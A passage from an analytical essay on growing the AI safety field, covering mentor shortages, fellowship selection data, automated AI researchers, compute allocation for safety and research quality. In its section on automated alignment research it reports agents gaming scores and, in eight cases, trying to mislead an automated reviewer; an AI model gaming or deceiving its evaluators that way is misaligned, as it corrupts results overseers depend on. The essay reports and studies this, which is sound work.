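| None | 12% | 10% |
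| Only 40% of juniors stay | 6% | 6% |
| All juniors stay | 15% | 12% |
| 60% of senior staff mentor | 24% | 18% |
| Each mentor has four juniors | 24% | 18% |
| Juniors need two years instead of four | 24% | 22% |

In the formula, doubling any of the first three inputs has the same effect as halving the training time, but some inputs can realistically change more than others. The share who stay can rise only from 80% to 100%, so better retention adds little unless the true figure is far below what MATS reports. Shorter training helps most, because the new senior staff can start mentoring sooner.

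The inputs also affect one another. A mentor with four juniors has less time for each, and if the juniors then need six years of training instead of four, growth is 12% rather than 18%. Senior staff who are persuaded to mentor also have less time for their own research. For someone who expects dangerous AI in three years, that isn't worthwhile unless the juniors do enough useful work while they learn.

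No one has measured these inputs for the whole field. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Even if the same mentors mentored in all three cohorts each year, each would supervise the equivalent of 0.7 full-time juniors. That is well below the two in the example, though many mentors also supervise colleagues in their regular jobs.

McAleese estimates that the number of technical staff as a whole is growing 21% a year. If the illustrative numbers are roughly right, the number of senior staff is growing about half as fast, and after five years each senior person would have around 60% more staff to guide than today.

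### Higher pay and experienced outsiders

Higher pay could bring in people who are already senior, without a four-year wait. But AI companies can pay researchers millions of dollars, and 80,000 Hours says the AI safety field can't match that. Safety organisations may get more for their money by raising pay for research managers and heads of operations. Technical jobs usually pay more than jobs in recruiting, training and supporting people, so people who could do either have a reason to choose research. A good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, and one who takes over planning and routine supervision could let each mentor take on more juniors.

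Recruiting experienced researchers from other fields could shorten the training time, since they may need months to learn about AI safety rather than years to learn how to do research. If a field with 300 senior staff recruited 30 such people a year, it would add 10 percentage points to its annual growth rate, nearly as much as all the training in the example adds.

In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in IT consulting. They found 403 firms offering machine-learning services, with about 3.3 million employees in total, and used keyword filters and language models to assess LinkedIn profiles. They estimated that about 1,100 of these employees had strong machine-learning research skills (80% interval about 250 to 3,200). If the central estimate is right, recruiting a tenth of them would enlarge the technical AI safety field by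 almost a fifth, based on McAleese's estimate of its size.

Schons and colleagues tested whether consultants could do the work by giving eight firms a three-day task. Each firm had to program a method that makes a model forget dangerous knowledge in stages and add it to an existing set of tests. Three firms did very well, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. Their prices ranged from a free trial to $350 an hour, or about $700,000 for one person working full-time for a year.

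Even the best firms wanted someone else, such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what to study and what counted as success. Consultants can therefore do more of the work that juniors now do, with less supervision, but they don't replace the people who set the direction. The trial was also a single task with clear instructions, so it is weak evidence of how consultants would handle a vague research problem.

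Experienced people who want to join permanently face other difficulties. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others found that employers asked about events they had attended and programmes they had completed, or didn't know how to judge a career in government or business. Hiring through trusted references makes sense for each employer, but it favours people who already know someone in the field. MATS (2026) reports that its selection process also gave more weight to references from AI safety organisations than to other references.

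Some newcomers can't find a mentor because they use unfamiliar methods. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), supervisors often discourage junior researchers who want to run studies with human participants, and some of these researchers hide their interest.

Employers have reasons for caution. A skilled manager who doesn't understand the risks may set the wrong priorities, and small organisations have little time to explain them. Some applicants with impressive operations experience also did worse than expected in work trials. Paid trials would be a better way to judge applicants than whether they know the field's vocabulary, and Teichman reports that some organisations want four-week trials to assess more people.

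### New organisations and less selective entry

Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks the field should create more organisations. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he says fellowship applications are growing by 80% a year, while the number of researchers put to work grows by only 25%. He blames a culture that gives researchers more status than people who start or run organisations. Kidd has also said a lack of founders, field-builders and grantmakers led to a "highly elite set of programs and job market". He is a founder himself and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

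More organisations would create more jobs, but most would also need experienced leaders. One reader struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder, though another asked whether that had been true of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. A senior researcher who leaves to start a group may stop supervising people at the old one. New organisations therefore help most when their founders come from outside the field, or when a founder's previous employer could not expand. Another reader said large organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already take on many people, although he thought sending them there would often have bad consequences.

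Programmes could also accept more people. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared the applications of three cohorts of fellows with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a coding test helped applicants get in but didn't predict their mentors' ratings.

These results come from only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, and MATS had already rejected the weaker applicants, who might have received much lower ratings. So applications may still be good at identifying people who would struggle. But they are poor at ranking the strongest candidates, so many of the 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026 were probably as good as many of the 126 who got offers. Admitting everyone on the waiting list would have made the cohort 50% larger.

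They would also have needed mentors, but mentors may not be as scarce as people say. Applications to mentor at MATS are growing by 120% a year, even faster than applications from fellows. According to the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, the programme accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. If a third of those it rejected could supervise a fellow adequately, it could nearly double its number of mentors.

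MATS could test whether its bar for mentors is too high by assigning one fellow each to some mentors it would normally reject. Outside researchers would then compare the fellows' work without knowing who had supervised it. If fellows with these mentors did nearly as well as the rest, the field would have more capable mentors than MATS currently accepts. The risk is that less experienced mentors would steer fellows towards easier and less useful problems.

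### Too small, or unable to grow faster

The field is too small in the sense that it lacks senior staff. One more experienced researcher or manager would be unusually valuable, partly because they would make several junior staff more useful. The same shortage makes one more junior person less valuable, since they may wait a year for a job or take one that someone almost as good would have filled.

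Whether the field can usefully grow therefore depends on who joins and when. Adding 1,000 inexperienced people in 2027 would probably achieve little, because few organisations could supervise them. The field would probably gain a great deal from 100 people who can lead projects. If 30 of them each mentored two juniors, the field could also put 60 more newcomers to work.

The shortage limits how fast the field should grow, but it doesn't show that the field is already the right size. Part of the shortage seems to come from cautious hiring and narrow ideas of who can mentor, so the limit isn't entirely fixed. A donor who offers an organisation money for new researchers should ask who will supervise them. If nobody has the time, the money may be better spent on a research manager or on trial periods for experienced outsiders.

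## Whether compute and AI researchers can replace scarce people

Money can rent computer chips faster than it can produce experienced mentors, so the shortage of people matters less if AI systems can do safety research. Donors would no longer have to wait for researchers to be trained. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of running one AI researcher at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At that rate, the $500,000 that buys a year of a researcher's work in the earlier examples would keep 14 AI researchers running day and night for a year, not counting the cost of the chips they need for experiments.

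### How much research AI systems already do

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July 2026 records and graded each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August its model Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

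Claude also studied how staff carried out each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so the estimate depends partly on a model's judgement of its own contribution. Even an accurate share of tasks would not measure how much faster the research goes.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

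METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, since a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. He uses this formula:

*speed of progress = constant × labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power for experiments<sup>0.45</sup>*

In a formula for software progress at AI companies, ten times as much labour, counting both people and AI, makes progress only 3.5 times as fast if computing power stays the same, because there isn't enough of it to test the extra ideas. A safety group that spends its whole budget on AI researchers will therefore run into diminishing returns. A group that can't double its labour can get the same speedup by using 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments. The formula probably fits safety experiments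 better than theory or policy.

Google, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development in its safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI helps with many steps but the slowest ones still limit overall progress. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a formal assessment rather than a remark in an interview.

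### AI researchers on alignment problems

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. They chose ten faults in small models that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

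For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents found a better method for all seven faults in the comparison, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were unequal. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck.

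The agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. This result was less expected, and it bears more directly on the mentor shortage. For faults that a test can score, Chen and colleagues detected no benefit from an experienced person's advice about methods.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the 72% the released model reached after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the audit covered the same ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the score is weak evidence about faults nobody had listed.

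### What people still have to do

In those experiments, people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) looked at how people and AI agents create such tests, and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. The two results are compatible because agents can search for ways to raise an existing score without much help, but are worse at deciding what to score.

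Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's most senior employees choose which problems are worth working on. Anthropic cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste this requires, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. At the smaller task of choosing a project's next step, one of Anthropic's models did better than the human researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for an earlier model. However, Anthropic tested the models on moments just before the researcher took a wrong turn, when a better choice was easiest to find.

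People also have to judge results that no test can settle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research is full of such judgements and that people make them badly. Researchers can't safely find out whether a powerful model is dangerous by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to study indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and decide how much it shows. In most sciences later work exposes a mistake, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous model before that happens.

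Evidence from several checks is also hard to combine, because their errors may be related. Suppose five checks each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. All five will miss it once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if the same mistaken assumption causes every error. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes because they share their training, so a thousand copies don't provide a thousand independent opinions. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval removes only the errors people notice.

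It is also unclear how far safety research can be trusted when it is done by the kind of system under study. Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents can't reliably locate this sort of cheating, so the true rate may be higher. Human checks would help, but they would take time from senior staff, who are already scarce.

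### Resolution's plan

Resolution, the nonprofit that received $160 million in July, hopes to avoid part of this problem by concentrating on theory. Its plan for "semiautomated alignment theory" brings together leading researchers from several areas, AI systems that help them reason, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution says it is starting now because the best models can make real theoretical progress, and because theory offers more ways to check whether an answer is right than experiments that only raise a score.

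The second reason is partly right. A computer can check a proof, but somebody still has to decide whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real AI system, and Bowkis and colleagues warn about this type of judgement. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, co-wrote that paper, so he almost certainly knows about the difficulty. His organisation is also hiring researchers, engineers and operations staff, and expects to need more computing power, more people or both later on. It is using AI to get more from scarce researchers rather than to replace them.

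Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, urges grantees to consider how larger budgets, including for computing, could increase their impact (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*).

### The same tools speed up capabilities research

AI companies have these tools too, and far more chips to run them on. If AI doubles the speed of both safety and capabilities research, a given level of capability arrives in half the time, and safety researchers get the same amount done before it arrives as they would have without AI. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 50% faster, they get three quarters as much done.

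Automation seems more likely to leave the safety field further behind capabilities research than to help it catch up, even if it makes the field much more productive. Capabilities research is well suited to automation because researchers can train a model, measure its performance and adjust. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly because harder faults may appear only when a model works for days, so each experiment would take longer. Automation will not make legislatures work twice as fast either.

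### Gan's model of a company's compute

How far behind depends partly on how companies divide their chips. Gan's model, which earlier gave a rough idea of what a one-third target for safety might achieve, also estimates the effect on the risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. It follows one company from the point where AI can do a programmer's job to the point where it outperforms the top experts. Danger rises with the models' ability, while safety knowledge, *S*, reduces it:

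*danger at a given moment = danger without safety research × e<sup>−S</sup>*

*growth of S per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety's share of compute / 5%))*

At the usual 5% share, a month of safety research removes about 8% of all later danger, and a year removes 64%. Tripling the share speeds up the research by a little over a third.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | 18 months | Example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
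| Chance of catastrophe with 5% of compute on safety | 75%, or 25% in a milder case | The same example; Gan added the milder case |
| The same chance after a 12-month pause at the start | 40%, or 10% in the milder case | Gan's reading of the group's judgement about a more cautious approach |
| Growth of total compute | Doubles every six months | Illustrative, but close to Anthropic's recent growth in spending |
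| Starting split | 50% capabilities, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumed |
| Service that customers may lose | 11.5% of the period's total, about two months' worth | Chosen by Gan |

If the company takes the extra compute from customers rather than from capabilities research, it can give safety 14.8% of all compute throughout, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Giving safety more compute early lowers the chance to 51%, with the same loss to customers. On this schedule, safety starts with over a third of all compute, and its share falls in steps to 5% by the midpoint of the models' progress. The early schedule works better because safety knowledge gained early reduces all later risk, and customers lose less while the models are weaker.

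In the milder case, the same approach lowers the chance from 25% to 14%. In both cases, it removes about 49% of the danger added up over the whole period.

That 49% depends mainly on the judgement about the pause, because Gan chose the 0.086 to make the model reproduce that judgement and used no data on real safety research to set it. By a rough calculation, if safety research were a tenth as productive and the starting risk were still 75%, the same plan would lower the risk only to about 73%. The model also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date and that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts.

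Another of the model's assumptions favours using compute for safety research early: progress depends on the share of the company's compute that safety research gets, regardless of the total. The company has eight times as many chips at the end as at the start, but using a third of them for safety research produces the same amount of knowledge at either point.

The extra compute could instead come from capabilities research. Taking a percentage point of compute from capabilities research removes about 25% more danger than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety research more time. But customers would then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research would free up when it finished. With the starting split above, customers are the better source if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute once the period ends. Otherwise, capabilities research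 should contribute as well.

The recommendation changes if capabilities research starts with more than about 64% of compute. In that case, capabilities research should give some up regardless of how much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses included free users, internal use and safety work, so capabilities research's share could be below 64%. Still, the accounts make capabilities research the more likely source of the chips.

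In Gan's model, compute produces safety knowledge without researchers to choose problems or judge results. Because the model is built on the assumption that compute can replace people, it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

### Whether headcount still measures the field

Counting people worked reasonably well when one researcher did roughly as much as another. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Anthropic had more than 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at once. That is 50 times McAleese's count of technical safety researchers, though nobody has said how many of them work on safety. AI can also help small teams do more. Gan wrote the compute paper alone, using Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, but a headcount would record only one person.

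Compute is also a flawed measure of safety effort. Сизов puts safety's share of compute at Anthropic at 6% to 12%, depending on which research counts as safety. As IT之家 notes, the company itself warned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't represent the whole effort. Larsen and Dean would count work that advances both safety and capabilities as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is sensible for a rule meant to slow AI down but would leave out most policy work and much theory.

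Headcount is now a poor guide to how much research the field can do on faults that a test can score, and spending on AI researchers and experiments is a better one. Headcount is still useful for policy, where McAleese found 500 of his 1,100 people, and for the supply of human judgement, provided the count separates senior researchers from everyone else. People who can choose good problems and spot misleading results are probably worth more to the field than before, because each can now direct many agents, while newcomers who mainly run routine experiments are probably worth less.

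## Whether rapid growth lowers the quality of the work

In a fast-growing field, many people are new. If the number of technical AI safety researchers rises by 21% a year, as McAleese estimates, and 5% of them leave each year, the median researcher has been in the field for less than three years. If the number rose by only 5% a year, the median would be nearly seven years.

People who worry that rapid growth lowers quality have different problems in mind. New researchers may be weaker than earlier ones. Employers and funders may favour safe, easily recognised projects because they have too many candidates to judge closely. Or researchers may crowd into a few fashionable topics and publish so much that new ideas go unread.

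A lower average quality of work isn't harmful in itself. Suppose 60 of a field's 600 researchers do excellent work, and 600 newcomers join, of whom only 30 do. The excellent share falls from 10% to 7.5%, but the number rises from 60 to 90. Unless the weaker newcomers' work is actively harmful, the expansion does net damage only if it stops more than 30 of the original 60 from doing excellent work, for example by taking up their time.

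### Whether newcomers are weaker

The little evidence available suggests that growth hasn't lowered quality. MATS now accepts a much smaller share of its applicants than in 2022, so it hasn't grown by being less selective, though the applicants themselves may have changed. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* reports on a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. Its 2024 fellows were more senior on average than the 2023 fellows and produced more work that was ready to publish. However, this is the organisers' own assessment of only two groups, and one would expect senior people to finish more papers. The organisers also noted more projects on present-day machine-learning systems, which some researchers would call progress and others a narrowing of the field.

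Looking only at selective programmes may miss the weakest work, since people who never get into one can still publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community in which newcomers can get trained, find funding and publish their own work without leaving it. Publishing outside journals isn't unusual, since established machine-learning researchers have largely given up on them too. But if a researcher's teachers, funders and readers all belong to one small community, an outsider may never get the chance to point out a weak method.

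### Whether incentives discourage ambitious research

In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) wished that the median AI safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems, and said that jobs and funding push people toward less ambitious ones. He mainly meant fundamental problems whose solution would sharply improve people's ability to control AI. His examples included the theory of deep learning, mathematical work on idealised agents, and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. He guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company.

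Such projects seldom have short-term milestones, so a funder can't easily tell whether one is going well. One commenter thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate most ambitious proposals, and that those people are busy and often prefer their own ideas. Growth could make this worse, because a thousand more junior researchers would write many more proposals, but few of these researchers could judge an unusual one. Overloaded grantmakers may then fall back on credentials and familiar topics.

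Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI control organisation Redwood Research, agreed with Braun about jobs, because AI companies push their staff towards whatever problems are important at the moment. He mostly disagreed about funding, and he thought ambition had done damage. His example was mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers use the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. He called it "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful. He also wished they had turned to practical aims sooner or been more careful about their claims.

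In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now worked on specific safety problems. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead, since he saw no way to understand models deeply and reliably before companies deploy human-level systems. He still thinks the methods are useful as one safeguard among several. An ambitious project that fails can still have been a good bet at the start. Shlegeris's argument depends on what these researchers would have done instead, which he didn't estimate.

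The history of interpretability may also support Braun's complaint. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but Braun doesn't count all of their work as ambitious. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. Braun considers applying it to a new problem, or improving it slightly, to be incremental. A few researchers may have started an ambitious project, and many of those who joined later may have chosen safer ones.

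Shlegeris has the better evidence on funding. Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical research aimed at stronger assurances of safety. That is equal to more than a quarter of the $140 million a year that Coefficient's technical team was giving. Two months later the foundation backed Resolution, whose plan centres on alignment theory. So funders don't avoid work just because it is ambitious. But Nadeau counted only researchers who already knew the field's literature very well, so funders may still avoid unfamiliar people with unfamiliar ideas.

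Telling many newcomers to be more ambitious would also be bad advice. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, pointed out that the median AI safety researcher is probably new to the field and perhaps to research, and that narrow projects give quick feedback. Braun agreed that narrow projects suit new researchers. Growth therefore lowers the median researcher's ambition even if nobody's incentives are wrong. Pfau suggested looking at the typical hour of research, weighted by experience, instead of the typical person. That might not remove the problem. Adam Shai, who also replied, thought that people with more research experience tend to have less ambitious plans, although ambitious plans take experience to carry out.

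### Whether researchers crowd into a few topics

Fellowship projects show what senior researchers want the next generation to work on. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the public lists of projects and mentors from the MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp programmes. Garg labelled each entry with its research themes and treated it as a bet on what newcomers should learn. This count is more current than a count of papers, which reflects choices people made months or years earlier.

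Shares by theme, however, can make popular themes seem to leave less room for others than they do, because a project can have several labels. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, and one, on detecting signs of deception inside a model, is labeled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. If every label counts, the shares add up to more than 100%. The same list includes a project on how to regulate the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Determining whether growth caused crowding would also require applying the same labels to lists from several years, not just one season.

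A 2026 history of 18 research directions in AI safety compiles 323 dated events from 2005 to mid-2026 and counts preprints using keyword searches. Funding and research attention rarely grew at the same time, and one often followed the other by years. Tests of dangerous abilities had no grants of their own in the data before 2024, then received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, before publications increased. In interpretability, publications grew first, from 69 papers in 2021 to 657 in 2025, with only about $1 million in grants.

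Grants alone cannot explain the growth of interpretability research. The gap between grants and growth is partly an artefact of the method, because the funding history leaves out what AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams and counts a $50 million investment in one interpretability startup separately from grants. Company jobs may have drawn researchers to the topic even though foundations did not.

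The paper counts give no clear sign that interpretability is crowding out other safety research. The history also has a broader count, in which AI safety papers rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Interpretability papers equalled about 20% of that total in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. These percentages are rough because the two counts use different search terms, but only a large error could hide a steady rise. Programmes can also correct an imbalance themselves. MATS once decided to move away from interpretability because the topic dominated its projects.

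Crowding into research as a whole is easier to see, since research fellows far outnumber other fellows. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, even though people in the field broadly agree that research isn't its most neglected career. *AI safety undervalues founders* adds that researchers often get better access to offices and advisers than founders do.

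### What happens in very large fields

The best evidence from outside AI safety comes from citations. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They sorted the papers into 241 subjects and examined how citation patterns varied with the number of papers published in a subject each year.

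In large fields, the same papers stayed the most cited. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of all citations. At 100,000 papers a year they received 16.7%, while the share of the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. New papers in large fields were also less likely ever to join the most-cited 0.1%, and they seldom built up a following gradually. The typical 1980 paper that reached the top 0.1% took about nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000.

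Chu and Evans also measured disruption. A paper scores above zero if later papers tend to cite it but not the older work it refers to, which suggests that it has replaced that work. A paper that mostly adds to older work scores below zero.

| Papers in the field per year | Papers scoring above zero | Papers reaching the top 5% of disruption scores | Correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's |
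|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 0.25 |
| 3,800, like AI safety in 2025 (interpolated) | about 36% | about 6% | about 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | about 0.5 (interpolated) |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 0.74 |

They propose two causes. First, readers with too many papers to follow understand each new one by relating it to work they already know, so authors have reason to avoid ideas that don't fit. Second, new ideas that arrive slowly each have time to spread from one group of researchers to the next, but when hundreds compete for attention at once, none may reach the whole field.

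The data can't prove that size is the cause. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, consider whether a young field tries many approaches, settles on a productive one and grows because of it. They found that size still mattered after allowing for the passage of time, but this doesn't exclude every such explanation. Disruption scores can also fall when the work is just as original, if authors cite more papers as a field grows.

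A stable list of famous papers doesn't prove that a field has stopped moving, either. The most-cited article in molecular biology, a 1976 method for measuring protein, had held first place every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans accept that hardly anyone would call the field stagnant. A blog commentary on their study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), notes that tools can still spread fast in a big field if a small laboratory can easily check that they work, as happened with gene editing and deep learning. Theoretical ideas spread less easily. If this is right, growth in AI safety would do less harm to methods that a test can score than to the theoretical work Braun wants more of.

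### Whether AI safety is large enough for this to matter

Chu and Evans found a gradual change rather than a threshold, with each tenfold increase in papers mattering about as much as the last. The pattern could therefore apply even to AI safety, which has a few thousand people at most and is far smaller than the fields with 100,000 papers a year. On their fitted curve, about 60% of papers would score above zero in a field with 351 papers a year, as AI safety had in 2021, and 36% would at AI safety's 2025 size. If AI safety follows this pattern, the change should already be noticeable, though a young field probably won't match the curve exactly.

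The number of papers is also growing faster than the number of researchers. Papers rose elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, while growth of 21% a year would have roughly doubled the technical staff. If each researcher reads as many papers as before, the average paper now gets about a fifth as many readers from within the field. The real fall is probably smaller, because many of the new papers come from academics who also read the field's papers, and because some authors may have started using the term "AI safety" for work they would have done anyway. At the 2025 growth rate, the field would pass 10,000 papers a year in 2027. AI agents that write up their own experiments could make this happen sooner without any increase in staff.

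If AI safety researchers belong to a larger field, limiting their number would barely reduce crowding. Many of them read and cite ordinary machine-learning papers, and artificial intelligence was already one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, so they may have worked in a crowded field all along. A separate community with its own meetings and reading lists might protect new ideas, but it would also bring the insularity that Transformer describes.

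### Why a larger field might still do better

A larger field can pursue more approaches at once. The history of research directions records 24 new AI safety organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and many had one to five people and a narrow speciality. That count partly reflects how thoroughly the author searched recent years. New groups bring new approaches only if they differ from one another, which is less likely when most apply to the same foundation. Adding grantmakers with different tastes would help more than adding groups alone.

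Advocates of a much larger field also point to medicine. Cancer research wastes much effort, but it has surely discovered more than a perfectly coordinated group of 300 scientists could have. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI safety, because cancer researchers eventually learn whether patients live longer. AI safety researchers get much weaker feedback, so a mistaken approach could occupy hundreds of them for years before anyone was sure it was mistaken.

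Weak feedback also makes bad work harder to ignore, because people can ignore it only if they recognise it quickly. Someone has to read a paper to find out that it is bad, and if Chu and Evans are right, overloaded readers also ignore good papers that look unfamiliar. Better filters would let researchers benefit from more work without reading all of it. For example, a respected journal could reserve space for unusual ideas, or funders could pay experienced researchers to review new papers in public.

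Admitting few people keeps the field small, but it also excludes good researchers. MATS can't reliably rank its strongest candidates, so a high bar turns away some of them along with weak ones. A high bar may also increase crowding, because an applicant with an unusual idea has to find a mentor who already likes it. To protect quality, a programme could instead admit more people and stop funding projects that are going badly after three months.

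### How to measure a fall in quality

Researchers could test whether growth has lowered the quality of AI safety research by choosing 50 papers at random from each year since 2021 and having experienced reviewers rate them without seeing the authors' names. Reviewers would often recognise the year from the models in the experiments, so they should judge things that don't depend on the date, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the authors checked an obvious alternative explanation.

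The total number of strong papers matters more than the average rating. If that total has risen, growth has probably helped even if the average has fallen. If it has stayed flat while the number of papers has risen elevenfold, the newcomers have added little. Comparing new and established authors would help explain any fall in ratings. If only new authors have lower ratings, that would suggest weaker entrants. If established authors' ratings have fallen too, that would suggest a problem with incentives, crowding or the time they now spend supervising.

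To test for crowding, someone could repeat Chu and Evans's analysis on AI safety papers and see whether the list of the 50 most-cited papers changes less each year. That may happen in any young field as it matures, so the analysis should also cover machine-learning topics of about the same age that grew more slowly.

Some of the data already exist. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* suggests using its records of more than 600 alumni to compare how experienced each fellowship's fellows were when selected. The same records could show whether that experience has changed over time. MATS has mentors' ratings of its fellows, but different mentors may apply different standards in each cohort, so one panel would need to rate a sample of projects from every cohort. Nobody appears to have published either comparison over time, or a blind rating of papers from different years.

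## Arguments that existential safety takes too much money and attention

Some critics want existential safety to shrink even if it could grow without losing quality. They say it draws attention away from people AI already harms, gives a few donors too much political power, prepares for the wrong dangers, or takes money from work on malaria and factory farming. Supporters tend to reply by repeating how large the risk is. That is a good reply to critics who think the risk is small, but several of these objections don't depend on its size.

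### Work on present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made an early version of the complaint in a 2022 essay for Wired. She argued that effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. In her view, the movement's donors had helped fund the race towards more general AI in the name of saving humanity, and the resulting systems were already doing harm. In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged readers of Scientific American to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Nature's editors took the same side that year, calling talk of existential risk "fearmongering" in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

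The complaint is most persuasive about officials and budgets. A legislature has time for only a few AI bills a year. Extinction will always sound more important than a faulty program refusing someone's welfare claim, so that person has to wait. Warnings about the future can also benefit AI companies, because a product powerful enough to end the world sounds like a good investment, and rules for hypothetical systems cost the companies nothing today. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

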